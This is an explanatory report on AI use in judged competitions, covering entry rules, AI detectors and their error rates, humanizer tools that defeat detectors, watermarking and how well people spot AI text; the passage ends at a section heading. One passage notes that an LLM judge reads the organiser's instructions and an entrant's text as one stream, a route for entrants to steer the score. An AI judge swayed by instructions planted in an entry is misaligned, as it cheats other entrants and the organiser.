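# AI-written entries and AI judges in contests, grant rounds and pitch competitions

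## What do judged competitions measure, and where does AI enter?

In a judged competition, entrants submit something, judges assess it, and the organiser gives a prize, a grant or a place on a programme to the entrants the judges rate highest. Entries for creative prizes include stories, poems and whole books. Research funders ask judges, usually other scientists, to read proposals for work that nobody has done yet. Start-up and innovation contests ask founders for pitches and business plans, and reward the best with investment or a place in an accelerator, a programme that trains young companies. In each case the judges draw conclusions from a text, often about people they have never met.

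Large language models (LLMs) affect both the writing and the judging of entries. An LLM is an AI system trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next, then trained further to follow instructions. It can write a short story or a grant proposal in seconds. When asked to mark the story out of ten, it generates the mark as text, in the same way it generated the story.

How much this matters depends on what the organiser wanted to learn. Creative prizes come closest to rewarding the text itself. The rules in The Booker Prizes' *Enter the Bukhman International Booker Prize 2027* give the award to the author and translator of the best eligible book "in the opinion of the judges". Even so, the prize honours people, and the book is the evidence of their skill. Grant reviewers read a proposal to judge whether the idea is good and whether the team can carry it out, not to reward its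 prose. The text of a pitch is weaker evidence still, since a fluent business plan does little to show that its founders can build and sell anything.

Writing a competent proposal used to take days and some command of the subject, so the proposal itself gave judges some evidence about the writer. Parker, writing from the perspective of charity funders in *AI and the future of funding applications*, says that AI-written text no longer necessarily represents "what a person/organisation knows or can deliver". Readers can still tell whether a story is good, but they have less reason to credit the named author. Funders can still assess an idea, though an LLM may have supplied that too. Written applications never gave much evidence of the ability to deliver, and Parker advises funders, in the longer term, to put more weight on track record and on what they know of applicants from working with them.

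An organiser that cares only about the finished text has no reason to ask who wrote it. The Straits Times' *New literary prize launched for books ‘written with AI’* (2026) reported that three French technology entrepreneurs took roughly that position in October 2026. Their Prix Pascal is for unpublished French fiction co-written with AI, and "only the work itself matters". At its launch, the prize had no jury and no declared prize money.

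### Degrees of AI use by entrants

Most organisers want to allow some uses of AI and ban others, so they have to say where the line falls. The lightest use is software that corrects spelling and grammar. Heavier uses, in increasing order, are having an LLM translate a text that the entrant wrote in another language, redraft paragraphs for tone or length, write passages from the entrant's notes, and write the whole entry from a one-line request. This scale doesn't cover ideas, because an entrant can take a plot or a hypothesis from an LLM and still write every word.

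Academic publishers have made the most careful attempt to separate these uses. The STM Association's *Recommendations for a Classification of AI Use in Academic Manuscript Preparation* (2025) lists nine activities, with separate categories for language correction, translation and drafting. Running a grammar checker over text that people mainly wrote counts as correction. Generating text from prompts counts as drafting, and so does using AI to "significantly expand on or rewrite" existing text. Whether a rewrite counts as drafting therefore depends on how "significantly" is interpreted, and any classification of this kind needs a similar word because the amount of AI editing varies continuously. *MixDetect* (2026), a method for locating AI edits word by word, measures that amount as the scope of the editing (how much of the text the AI touched) multiplied by its intensity (how heavily). Lightly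 smoothing half the words can therefore produce the same total as rewriting a tenth of them from scratch, though few organisers would regard the two entries as equivalent.

The Science Fiction and Fantasy Writers Association (SFWA) originally excluded works "wholly written" with LLM tools from its Nebula Awards and asked other entrants who used LLMs only to disclose it. Read literally, these rules admitted a novel in which an LLM had written all but one chapter. *AMENDED RULES for the Nebula Awards* (Ristau, 2025) announced a stricter version on 19 December 2025, the same day that an email had explained the original rules to writers. The ban now covered works written "either wholly or partially" by LLMs, and disclosing any LLM use during the writing process led to disqualification. Three days later, SFWA's board apologised for its "approach and wording".

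The new wording is strict enough to raise the opposite problem, since LLMs are now built into ordinary word processors and search engines. SFWA's *Advocacy Corner* (2026) therefore lists examples of what disqualifies a work and what does not. By contrast, *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI) in our grant application process*, from Wellcome, a British foundation that funds health research, divides permitted AI use into "minimal", which applicants need not declare, and "substantive", which they must.

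| What the AI does | Wellcome grant applications | SFWA rules for the Nebula Awards |
|---|---|---|
| Corrects spelling | Allowed, no declaration | Generally acceptable |
| Translates into English | Allowed, no declaration | No explicit example |
| Rewrites sentences | Allowed without declaration to improve the English or cut words | Disqualifies |
| Suggests ideas | Allowed with declaration | Disqualifies, on the rule's wording ("at any point during the writing process") |
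| Drafts a passage | Allowed with declaration, for example an abstract | Disqualifies |
| Writes a whole section with no human involvement | Forbidden | Disqualifies |

The two organisations disagree about the use of AI for rewriting, ideas and drafting passages. Both positions are reasonable, because a fiction prize judges the sentences themselves, while a medical funder reads them to assess the proposed research.

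Organisers of the same kind also disagree with each other. The Research Funders Policy Group's *Funders joint statement*, which Wellcome, UK Research and Innovation and other British funders revised in June 2026, permits AI for translation, hypotheses and abstracts. The Dutch foundation NLnet (2026), which funds open internet technology, had also allowed moderate, documented use, but in October 2026, after a surge of weak proposals, it barred generative AI from proposal writing except to support accessibility needs. Organisers also disagree about translation. The Caine Prize for African Writing will not accept AI-translated stories for 2027, according to Entangled Text's *Caine Prize opens 2027 entries with an AI ban* (2026). It also rejects AI-generated text that a person has edited, but still allows spelling and grammar tools. Because an entrant can break one organiser's rules by doing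 what another expressly permits, a bare "no AI" on an entry form gives entrants almost no guidance.

### What a detector reports

Organisers who forbid some degree of AI use need a way to catch it. SFWA relies on authors' good-faith statements. Other organisers use detectors, software that estimates from a text's wording whether AI wrote it. A detector usually returns a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which an entry counts as suspect.

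A detector's false positive rate is the share of human-written texts that it wrongly flags as AI-written, and its false negative rate is the share of AI-written texts that it misses. Raising the threshold for flagging a text reduces false positives but increases false negatives. Both rates also depend on the texts being tested. *Style as a Confound* (2026) ran detectors on 135,389 pairs of academic documents, before and after professional editing, and found that false positive rates differed widely between detectors on the same human-written texts.

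Even accurate rates do not answer the organiser's real question, which is how likely it is that a flagged entry broke the rules. That depends also on the base rate, the share of all entries that really are AI-written. If b is the base rate, the share of flagged entries that AI wrote is

b × (1 − false negative rate) ÷ [b × (1 − false negative rate) + (1 − b) × false positive rate].

Suppose a prize receives 1,000 stories and uses a detector that wrongly flags 2% of human work and misses 20% of AI work. If AI wrote 100 of the stories, the detector catches 80 of them and also flags 18 of the 900 human-written ones, so about four in five flagged stories are AI work. If AI wrote only 10, the same detector catches 8 and flags about 20 human-written stories, so most of the flags are wrong. Organisers seldom know what share of entries AI wrote, so they seldom know which case applies.

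Many entries are mixed text, in which a person and an AI each wrote part or one revised the other's work, so they don't fit the division into human and AI entries used so far. Flagging a mixed entry settles very little unless the rule says how much AI is too much.

### Degrees of AI use by judges

The lightest uses of AI in judging don't involve giving it the entry. Wellcome lets its reviewers use AI to check whether somebody has already done similar research, or to polish the language of a review, so long as they do not put the confidential application into the tool. Administrative uses go a step further. Wellcome's staff may use secure tools to check whether an application is eligible and within a scheme's remit, and the Association of Commonwealth Universities (ACU) allows AI to support administrative tasks but not to assess or select applicants. Parker suggests that charity funders could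 also use AI to triage large numbers of applications and group them by theme. In heavier uses, an LLM can summarise entries for the judges, write a full assessment for them to consider, supply a score that counts towards the result, or pick the winners. The Research Funders Policy Group rules out letting AI pick the winners. The Commonwealth Foundation, which runs the Commonwealth Short Story Prize, says it does not use AI to judge stories at any stage.

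These steps are less separate than the policies suggest. An eligibility check can eliminate an application just as a low score can, and a judge who reads only an AI summary is judging the summary rather than the application. Academic conferences, which choose papers much as funders choose proposals, already use AI at several of these steps. Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) report in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* that one major AI conference, ICLR, used LLMs in 2026 to screen papers before review, and that another, AAAI, supplied complete AI-written reviews alongside the human ones.

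An AI judge is an LLM that scores or ranks entries, a practice researchers call "LLM-as-a-judge". There are two main forms. In the first, the organiser gives the model one entry and a set of criteria and asks for a mark. The AI reviewers that Baumann and colleagues tested work this way, taking in a paper and returning a summary, strengths, weaknesses, questions and a rating. In the second, the model compares two entries and picks the better one, and the organiser builds a ranking from many such choices.

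An AI judge that marks entries one at a time needs only one reading per entry, but a ten-point scale cannot separate 500 entries without many ties. Comparing entries in pairs forces a decision between close rivals but takes far more readings, because n entries make n(n − 1)/2 possible pairs, or 19,900 for 200 entries. It also adds a source of error, because one entry in each pair has to come first and the order can affect the result. Both methods have a weakness that human judges do not, because the model receives the organiser's instructions and the entrant's words as one stream of text, and nothing guarantees that it will keep them apart.

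### Four tests of fair evaluation

Whether the judge is a person, a panel or a model, an evaluation is fair to the extent that it passes four tests.

1. Scores track what the organiser means to reward.
2. Like entries get like scores.
3. No group of entrants loses out for something irrelevant to the award.
4. Entrants cannot raise their scores without improving their entries.

A judge can pass some of these tests and fail the rest badly. One who gave every entry seven out of ten would be consistent, impartial and impossible to game, but useless. A judge who knows good science but marks down clumsy English may pass the first test fairly well and still fail the third. The tests apply to screening as well as scoring. *Style as a Confound* found that some detectors were often more likely to label text as AI-written after professional editing, which could hurt writers who pay for editing because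 English is not their first language.

Baumann and colleagues set two conditions for any automated reviewing. One, which is close to the fourth test, is that nobody should be able to raise a score by trivial means while the scientific content stays the same. The other is that automation must preserve the diversity of expert opinion. This is mostly compatible with the second test, though the two seem to conflict. An entrant can fairly ask for a stable result, and a panel whose members notice different things can deliver one once somebody combines their views. Five identical opinions would also give a stable result, but no more information than one opinion.

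### How noisy human judging is

Human panels do not do particularly well on the second test. The best evidence comes from NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference that accepts about a quarter of the papers it receives. In *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) describe an experiment they ran as its programme chairs in 2021. They picked 10% of the submitted papers at random, made a second copy of each, and randomly split a double-sized set of reviewers between the two copies. Neither group of reviewers knew that the other existed. After early withdrawals and rejections, 882 papers remained.

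The two committees reached opposite decisions on 203 of the papers, or 23.0%. Each committee accepted about 22.7% of its papers, and two committees accepting that share at random would disagree on 2 × 0.227 × 0.773, or 35.1%. Reviewing therefore produced only about a third less disagreement than a lottery would have. Each committee rejected about half (50.6%) of the papers that the other accepted, so rerunning the process would change about half of the accepted list.

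Some of the disagreement between committees is harmless. The disagreement rate falls to 16.0% if decisions that the committees themselves noted could have gone the other way are counted as agreement. When the chairs later showed senior reviewers the other committee's file, the reviewers called the paper borderline in 48% of their answers and conceded that the other committee had been right in only 7%. In other cases, one committee had found a flaw, such as an incorrect proof, that the other had missed. On 24 papers, both committees were unanimous but reached opposite conclusions.

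The finding most relevant to prizes is how little the committees agreed when they were most selective. NeurIPS chooses a few accepted papers for talks or special mention. One set of committees chose 29 of the duplicated papers for this and the other chose 25, but they agreed on only three, which is 8% better than chance. These choices also weigh how interesting a paper is to a broad audience, so they may be more subjective than ordinary acceptance, but choosing the best short story is also subjective. A competition that picks one winner from hundreds of entries is selecting at the level where human panels' choices looked closest to random.

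The result does not look like a fluke of one year, because NeurIPS committees split on 43 of 166 papers, or 25.9%, in a similar experiment in 2014. If anything, 23.0% slightly understates the disagreement, because it counts as agreement 118 papers that their authors withdrew after seeing the first reviews; without those the rate is 26.6%. Some authors also put more effort into defending whichever copy had the better scores, which may have skewed the comparison. Nobody has repeated the experiment since, but Huang (2026), in *The Review Lottery*, estimated from the public scores of ICLR papers between 2017 and 2025 that two committees there would disagree on 20–25% of papers. Individual reviewers do worse than committees. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) drew on 26,731 submissions to 46 conferences and found that independent reviewers agreed on which of two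 papers was better 61.0% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

More careful reviewing might not remove all of this. Beygelzimer and colleagues also surveyed authors, and found that co-authors ranking their joint papers disagreed with each other about a third of the time. If co-authors cannot agree on which of their papers is best, there may be no single correct ranking for judges to find.

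An AI judge should therefore be compared with a second human panel, not with an imaginary correct answer. At an acceptance rate like that of NeurIPS, a model that disagrees with the panel on a fifth of entries has done no worse than another group of experts would. Models can already be more consistent than human panels. *APRES* (2026) compared committees of LLM reviewers with one another and found that they could disagree significantly less often than the NeurIPS committees had. This result is encouraging only for the second test, because models with similar training can share a mistake and agree on it every time.

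## How reliably can software detect an AI-written entry?

A detector works from the finished text alone, comparing it with what people and language models usually produce. The best detectors of 2026 are rarely wrong about text written entirely by a person or entirely by an AI. They are much less reliable on text that a person and an AI both worked on, and on AI text that somebody has disguised.

### How detectors work

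Statistical detectors measure how predictable a text is. An LLM gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), so a detector can run an LLM over an entry and record how probable each of the writer's actual choices was. The usual summary is perplexity:

perplexity = exp[−(1/N) × Σ log p(token | the tokens before it)],

where N is the number of tokens and the sum runs over all of them. Perplexity is low when the text mostly uses the words the model expected. LLMs tend to generate probable words, so their text tends to have lower perplexity than human text.

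Low perplexity can also have innocent causes. A routine business letter is predictable whoever wrote it, and the Declaration of Independence is extremely predictable to LLMs because it appears many times in their training data. Later methods try to correct for this. DetectGPT changes a few words and measures how far the text's probability drops. Binoculars uses two LLMs and divides the text's perplexity by the perplexity one model assigns to the other's predictions for the same passage. An odd subject raises both, so it affects the ratio less. According to the research organisation Epoch AI, the commercial detector GPTZero combines perplexity with "burstiness", the amount by which predictability varies across the text.

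Trained classifiers learn to distinguish human from AI writing from examples. *Interpreting Pangram* (Ronacher, 2026) describes how the company Pangram builds the training data for its detector. Pangram collects texts by people and has an LLM write a new text on the same topic as each one, so that the classifier can't learn to tell them apart by topic. It also has LLMs edit parts of the human texts, so that the training data includes mixed text. It then looks for human texts that the current version wrongly flags and trains on those too, which should reduce false positives.

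Nobody can read off from a trained classifier exactly what it has learned, but experiments give some clues. Shill and Nandi (2026), in *Attacking Only Half the Data*, found that making the wording less predictable badly hurt statistical detectors and hardly affected two trained classifiers, which suggests that the classifiers respond to style more than to probability. Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, found that scores from Pangram and GPTZero rose with the share of long words and academic vocabulary in a text, and fell with the share of numbers and symbols. The correlations were modest, at most about 0.35, and the sample mixed human abstracts with AI rewrites, so they do not show that long words alone will get an honest writer flagged. Detectors may also depend on habits that LLMs acquire late in training: text from models without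 instruction training often looks human to commercial detectors, according to earlier research that Wang, Zhu and Chen (2026) cite in *Humanized but Still True?*

The score from Pangram's latest major version is the probability that a text is AI-generated plus half the probability that it is AI-assisted, according to eesel AI's *Pangram 4 review*. A text scores 0.5 if the classifier rates it as certainly AI-assisted, or as equally likely to be pure AI or pure human. An organiser who reads 0.5 as "a 50% chance of cheating" would be wrong in the first case and might be wrong in the second, because the formula doesn't account for how common AI entries are in that competition.

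### Accuracy on wholly human and wholly AI text

Early AI detectors had a bad reputation. A much-cited 2023 test of 14 tools, mentioned by the publication Indicator, found that they were "neither accurate nor reliable". Commercial detectors have improved a great deal since then.

Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, tested four detectors on 1,992 human passages from before 2020: 1,000 excerpts from novels, 300 news articles, 200 blog posts, 200 Amazon reviews, 192 résumés and 100 restaurant reviews. Each of four LLMs, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4, wrote 1,992 counterparts of similar content and length. Three detectors were commercial (Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai). The fourth was a free classifier trained on output from GPT-2, a much older model.

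| Detector | Human novel excerpts flagged | AI novel excerpts missed, by model | Highest false positive rate in any genre | Highest false negative rate in any genre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0% | 0% | 0.8% | 2.0% |
| GPTZero | 0.5% | 0–3.2% | 2.4% | 7.0% |
| Originality.ai | 0.3% | 0–0.6% | 2.2% | 4.5% |
| Free classifier | 53% | 3–22% | 78% | 51% |

These figures overstate the accuracy of all four detectors, because Jabarian and Imas tuned each one's threshold for each genre on the same passages they used to test it. An organiser can't do that with entries of unknown origin. With the threshold fixed at 0.5 for every detector and genre, Pangram still flagged no human passages and missed 1.3% to 2.7% of the AI ones, depending on which model wrote them. But Originality.ai missed 37% of the passages by Claude Opus 4.

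Adjusting a detector's threshold to reduce one kind of error increases the other, so Jabarian and Imas propose that an institution first set a "policy cap", the highest false positive rate it will tolerate. The institution then sets each detector's threshold to stay under that cap on texts known to be human, and compares how much AI text each detector misses. This makes detectors comparable even though their raw scores mean different things. At a cap of 0.5%, only Pangram met the limit without losing much of its ability to catch AI text.

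Jabarian and Imas also tried a cap of 0.01%, and reported that Pangram still missed only about 1% of AI text from most models. But their sample is too small to confirm a rate as low as 0.01%. One error in 1,992 passages is a rate of 0.05%, and even zero errors would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.15%.

Larger tests have since narrowed the range. Pangram reports that version 4 flagged 0.0041% of a million English web texts, or about one in 24,000. An outside study, *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026), ran Pangram 4 on 20,100 web pages from a control period expected to contain no AI text, and the detector flagged two. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) tested version 4.1 on 9,687 human documents in English and found no false flags, although one member of the team works at Pangram.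 A false positive rate of around 1 in 10,000 is therefore believable for ordinary English prose.

That rate may not hold for every kind of entry. Pangram warns that version 3.3 was more prone to false positives on bullet points, templated writing and dense equations, all of which appear in grant proposals. It also advises users to remove headers and instructions before running a check, so a funder would need to remove the wording of its own form.

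False positive rates also differ between companies' products. Epoch AI tested the versions available in June 2026 on 495 passages by established writers, all published before ChatGPT. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of them as AI-written, while Originality.ai flagged 19, of which 16 were fiction. Its false positive rate on published short stories was 10%, far above the 0.3% that Jabarian and Imas had found for an older version on novels. A literary prize that chose Originality.ai because of the 2025 figures would have wrongly flagged many human writers' entries.

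Epoch AI also had three LLMs write 297 passages from a brief request and another 297 in imitation of particular authors. The detectors missed 1% or less of the plain AI text but between 10% and 18% of the imitations. Most of those misses were in scientific writing, where each detector missed about a quarter of the imitations or slightly more. They missed only 1% to 5% of the fiction imitations. Research funders may therefore find it harder than literary prize organizers to catch applicants who have an LLM imitate their earlier work.

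Detectors are also less reliable on short texts. Jabarian and Imas found that on passages under 50 words, Pangram wrongly flagged up to 2.5% of human texts and GPTZero up to 3.3%, depending on the genre. Open detectors can do much worse. Shill and Nandi tested one at a threshold meant to flag 1% of human texts, and it flagged 61% of those cut to 50 words. Pangram's engineer Masrour explains that it does not accept texts under 50 words because a phrase or two is too little for any classifier to work with. Haiku contests and funders that want to check one-line answers on a form therefore have no usable detector.

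### Text that a person and an AI both shaped

Text that mixes human and AI writing is probably common. Pangram cites an OpenAI study in which two-thirds of writing requests to ChatGPT were to modify the user's own text.

In *ARB*, Perrone and Romano (2026) measured how LLM rewriting affects detection. They took 1,800 human texts (news, stories and web pages) and made three further versions of each: one that an LLM wrote directly, one in which an LLM rewrote the human text, and one in which an LLM rewrote its own version. They set five open detectors to flag 1% of the human originals. The two best, Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars, caught 91% and 94% of the directly generated text, but only 31% and 15% of the human text that an LLM had rewritten. They still caught 78% and 83% of the text when the LLM rewrote its own version, so rewriting alone doesn't explain the drop for human text. Something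 that survives from the human original, perhaps its structure or less predictable words, makes the rewritten version harder to detect.

Both of those detectors are statistical, and the texts came from four small open models. Statistical methods seem to work less well on newer models. Wang and colleagues instructed newer models from 2026 to rewrite human texts in a stereotypically AI style. On these rewrites, the same two detectors did worse than chance, more often scoring the human original as the machine text.

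Karr and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash "refine" 642 published abstracts in chemistry, computer science, political science and theology. Pangram 3.2, a trained classifier, flagged 64% of the refined abstracts from 2013–2015 and 80% of those from 2023–2025. GPTZero flagged 38% and 49%, respectively. Neither detector flagged any of the original 2013–2015 abstracts.

Karr and colleagues call these edits light and treat the flags as a risk to honest writers. However, their prompt asked the LLM to improve the prose and make it sound more human, which goes well beyond correcting grammar. Whether flagging such text is a mistake depends on the competition. Wellcome lets applicants use AI to improve their English without declaring it, so it could not use a detector that flags four in five such texts to test for misconduct. Under SFWA's rule for the Nebula Awards, the same flags would be correct, and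 the 20% of texts that Pangram passed would be the errors. ARB's results also depend on the competition's rules, because missing rewritten human text is a failure under SFWA's rule but matters little to Wellcome.

Pangram and GPTZero can also classify a text as "mixed", but in Pangram's own test, its detector classified only 65.17% of mixed texts correctly. It called nearly 28% human and about 7% wholly AI, according to 송 (2026), *팬그램 CEO, 사람 글 오탐은 1만 건에 1건이지만 혼합 글은 65.17%만 맞혔다*, a Korean news report. Pangram's chief executive, Max Spero, released the figures in a warning to users who believe the product is perfect, and conceded that it can overestimate AI's share of a text. Being classified as wholly AI is the most worrying error for an entrant who used AI within the rules, because it implies that they wrote none of the entry.

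A mixed verdict is also weaker evidence that any AI was involved. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested GPTZero and Pangram on application essays submitted before ChatGPT existed. Very few were labeled "AI". Counting "mixed" verdicts as well, including those GPTZero gave with low confidence, raised its false positive rate about tenfold. Pangram's rate also rose sharply when mixed verdicts were counted.

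A detector can give conflicting results for part of a text and the whole. In *I Wouldn't Say Pangram is Broken, But I Would Say That It's* Brittle, the essayist deBoer (2026) reported that Pangram rated a section of about 300 words as 100% AI, then rated the 5,000-word essay containing it as 100% human, both with high confidence. deBoer says no LLM had touched either. *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (2026) reports that Pangram 4.1 rated an article as 93% human although it openly quoted long passages by ChatGPT, and that some sentences changed category when only the text around them changed. These single cases give no error rate, but they show that somebody who tries enough extracts from a winning story may eventually find one that is flagged as AI. A flag on an extract should therefore count for little when the whole entry passes.

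### Humanizers

Some entrants will try to avoid detection with a humanizer, a tool that rewrites AI text so that detectors classify it as human writing. Tests of how well this works have produced very different results. Jabarian and Imas put all their AI passages through one commercial humanizer, and Pangram still caught nearly all the longer ones, while GPTZero missed about half or more in most genres. Karr and colleagues used a different humanizer on their AI-written and AI-refined abstracts, and both detectors missed nearly all of them (97% to 98% for Pangram and 96% for GPTZero).

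The difference probably comes from the particular products and versions. Pangram 4 came out in July 2026, after the version that Karr and colleagues tested, and the company claims that it resists humanizers, according to the technology news site The Decoder. There is some outside evidence that detectors have caught up with at least one tool. Wang and colleagues analysed the October 2026 round of a public leaderboard, in which seven commercial detectors scored the output of 11 humanizers. The brand that had defeated both detectors in the abstracts study averaged a "human" probability of only 0.13. But the most successful tool averaged 0.96, so an organiser still can't assume that a clean result means a human author.

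All 11 humanizers changed or dropped a number, name or quoted phrase in at least 35% of the documents that contained one. Even when quoted phrases are not counted, 10 of the 11 altered a number or name in at least 20% of documents. These changes may not matter in a short story, but in a grant proposal they could corrupt a sample size or a budget. A reviewer who checks such details might catch an entry that the detector missed.

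### What the error rates mean for a large competition

How often a flag is wrong also depends on how many entries AI wrote. Suppose a prize receives 7,806 entries and uses a detector that catches 95% of AI-written entries, with a false positive rate of 0.5%, the cap that Jabarian and Imas call stringent. If 10% of the entries are AI-written, the detector correctly flags about 742 and wrongly flags 35. If only 1% are AI-written, it correctly flags 74 and wrongly flags 39, so people wrote about a third of the flagged entries.

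The table repeats the calculation for a detector that catches only 20% of AI work, a rate in the range ARB found for rewritten human text, and for a false positive rate of 1 in 10,000.

| AI-written entries | AI work caught | False positive rate | Correct flags | False flags | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 95% | 0.5% | 742 | 35 | 95% |
| 1% | 95% | 0.5% | 74 | 39 | 66% |
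| 10% | 20% | 0.5% | 156 | 35 | 82% |
| 1% | 20% | 0.5% | 16 | 39 | 29% |
| 10% | 95% | 0.01% | 742 | 0.7 | 99.9% |
| 1% | 95% | 0.01% | 74 | 0.8 | 99% |
| 10% | 20% | 0.01% | 156 | 0.7 | 99.6% |
| 1% | 20% | 0.01% | 16 | 0.8 | 95% |

If the false positive rate were 1 in 10,000, the prize's organiser would expect less than one false flag a year, and a flag would be strong evidence even if AI entries were rare and the detector missed most of them. If the rate were 0.5%, a flag might be very weak evidence. The false positive rate therefore matters far more than the headline accuracy when an organiser is deciding whether to believe an accusation.

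A low false positive rate doesn't make the ban effective, though. If 10% of the entries are AI-written and the detector catches a fifth of them, it misses more than 600, which will tend to come from the entrants who tried hardest to hide their use of AI. The calculation also leaves out mixed text, which neither error rate covers.

Checking only a shortlist lowers the chance of wrongly flagging anyone. With 20 finalists who all wrote their own work, a false positive rate of 0.5% means about a one in ten chance of wrongly flagging at least one. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, the chance is 0.2%. Running a second detector on flagged entries can also help, provided the two make different mistakes. In the study of web pages, Pangram flagged none of the 1,593 control pages that an open detector had flagged. Two detectors with similar training data might make more of the same mistakes, and multiplying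 their false positive rates would then make the evidence look stronger than it is.

### Do the errors fall on second-language writers?

Shill and Nandi recount a 2023 finding by Liang and colleagues that detectors of the time wrongly flagged as AI-written more than 60% of essays from TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. The likely reason is that many detectors then relied on how predictable the text was, and people writing in a second language tend to use more common words and simpler sentences.

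Newer evidence is more reassuring but thin. Pangram says that version 3.3 reduced false positives on non-native English, but offers no outside check. *Pangram works, please stop committing fraud* (Whitcomb, 2026) reports that another blogger ran Pangram on 150 articles published in the *Pan African Review* before 2024, and it flagged none. The test was prompted by a claim that detectors penalise the careful English that African schools teach. The result counts against a large bias of the kind seen in 2023, but zero flags in 150 articles is compatible with a false positive rate of up to 2%, and many of the magazine's contributors may have written English all their lives.

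A bigger risk now may come from the help that second-language writers use. A proposal drafted in imperfect English and then polished by an LLM is much like the refined abstracts, most of which Pangram flagged. Pangram also acknowledged that version 3.3 gave slightly more false positives on human text that had gone through Google Translate. A funder that allows both kinds of help and then screens with a detector would suspect its second-language applicants more often, even if the detector treated everyone's unaided writing alike. Karr and colleagues raise this concern but did not test multilingual writers as a group.

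Detectors also miss more AI text in languages other than English. On non-English samples from a multilingual benchmark, Pangram 4 caught 71% of AI text and an open detector caught 36%, according to *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*. A competition that bans AI text but accepts entries in several languages would therefore catch a larger share of the AI entries written in English.

Differences between academic fields are harder to interpret. Among the untouched abstracts from 2023–2025, Pangram flagged 27% in theology and 2% in chemistry. Theologians may use AI more, or the detector may wrongly flag their prose more often. Since it flagged no theology abstracts from 2013–2015, AI use probably accounts for a good part of the gap, though nobody knows how the recent abstracts were written.

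### Asking a chatbot whether AI wrote it

Anyone can paste a story into a general chatbot and ask whether AI wrote it, as the literary magazine Granta did in 2026 with a disputed prize story. Until recently, the answer was little better than a guess. Desai and colleagues gave 72 LLMs the same instructions and the same 860 documents. GPT-4o, from 2024, correctly judged who wrote the prose 55% of the time, where guessing would score 50%. GPT-5.2, from 2025, reached 75%.

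The best current models did far better on that sample, reaching 93% to 94%. In a larger run over 36,427 documents, Gemini 4 Carbon and Pangram 4.1 each caught 97% of wholly AI-written texts, and Gemini wrongly flagged one of the 9,687 human documents. Price may also attract organisers, since GPT-6.1 Sol performed about as well and cost $27 per 1,000 documents, compared with $376 for Pangram at its standard rate.

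A chatbot's error rates as a detector depend on the model and the prompt. Desai and colleagues' prompt told each model to list its observations with quotations, weigh them, and then estimate the AI share of the prose and of the ideas separately. Asking for the observations first improved accuracy, but the choice of model matters even more. With the same prompt, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, whose weights anyone can download, wrongly judged about 14% of the wholly human documents to be AI prose. Wang and colleagues put one plain question to Jev, a general-purpose decision model. It was good at ranking AI drafts above human texts, but at the obvious cut-off of 0.5 it called 24% of the human texts AI. An organiser who types a question into whichever chatbot is to hand therefore doesn't know whether its false positive rate is nearer 0.01% or 24%.

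Chatbots also give reasons, which a judge may find more persuasive than a bare score, but the reasons can be bad. Claude Opus 5.5 sometimes argued that a text must be human because it contained a date from before LLMs existed. On texts where a person had supplied the ideas and AI had written the prose, its accuracy was 80% overall but 35% when it used this argument.

Some of the documents were stories that people had written in their own words from a plot supplied by an LLM. Claude Fable 5.2 identified the plot as AI-generated in 98% of these stories, while other leading models did so in 30% to 80%. If that result holds up on real entries, organisers who ban AI-generated ideas could for the first time get some evidence of where an idea came from. However, a writer accused of taking a plot from an AI would find it very hard to prove otherwise.

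### Watermarks

A watermark would avoid some of this guesswork, because the model's maker plants a signal in the text as the model generates it. In one common design, a secret key and the preceding tokens (words or parts of words) determine how the vocabulary is divided into two lists at every step, and the model slightly favours tokens from the first list. Readers don't notice the difference, but anyone with the key can count the favoured tokens. If each list holds half the vocabulary, a human text of 400 tokens should contain about 200 favoured ones, with a standard deviation of 10. A text with 250 is five standard deviations above that, which would happen by chance less than once in a million texts.

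Perrone and Romano point out that watermarking needs the cooperation of the model's maker, because only whoever runs the model can add the signal or keep a log of its output. A contest organiser can't add a watermark afterwards, and checking for one requires the key or a checking service from every maker whose model an entrant might have used. People who run an open model on their own computer can leave the watermark out, and heavy rewriting weakens it, so the absence of a watermark doesn't show that a person wrote the text.

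Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of systems that generate text to mark the output in a machine-readable form, so that others can detect it as AI-generated. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the starting date, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed allowing more time for systems already on the market. The requirement doesn't cover AI that assists with standard editing or doesn't substantially alter what the user put in, so an entry written by a person and polished with AI could lawfully carry no mark.

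## Can human judges and readers tell?

Recognising AI writing is different from disliking it. In experiments that separate the two, most readers recognise AI text little better than chance, and general readers often prefer it when they don't know its source. Readers also tend to mark a text down when told that an AI wrote it.

### How often people guess right

*Is it Cake or is it AI?* (Ramos, 2026) reviews 30 experiments from 2025 and early 2026 in which people tried to tell AI content from human content. Several of the tasks resemble the work of a selection panel. Seventeen medical school admissions readers correctly judged whether personal statements were written by AI or a person 56% of the time. Twenty surgeons reading full-length manuscripts in their own field were right 54% of the time, and 60 trainee teachers reading student essays were right 49.9% of the time. Average accuracy across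 all the studies of application statements, manuscripts and essays was 58%, so knowing the subject doesn't seem to help much.

The exceptions include two raters for a physical therapy programme, who identified AI-written statements with 97% and 99% accuracy, and two poetry critics, who both spotted the AI poem they were looking for. Ramos counts only two of 24 results on text as reliably better than chance, but this method makes it too hard for small studies to pass. It bases the margin of error on the number of readers and ignores how many texts each one read, so no result from two people could pass. The three largest text experiments, each with 565 to 600 readers, are a better guide. In two of them, readers performed at about chance level, and in the third they were 66% accurate on stories in Hungarian.

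Other studies found accuracy in the same range. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites six experiments in which 4,600 participants judged whether AI had written self-presentations, the short texts people write to describe themselves. Participants were right 50–52% of the time. The paper also cites a study in which training readers to recognise text by GPT-3, an early LLM, raised their accuracy to only about 55%. In *A moral Turing test* (2026), people judged whether a person or an LLM had written the justification for a choice. Their accuracy was consistently above chance but below 75%.

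### Readers who are good at it

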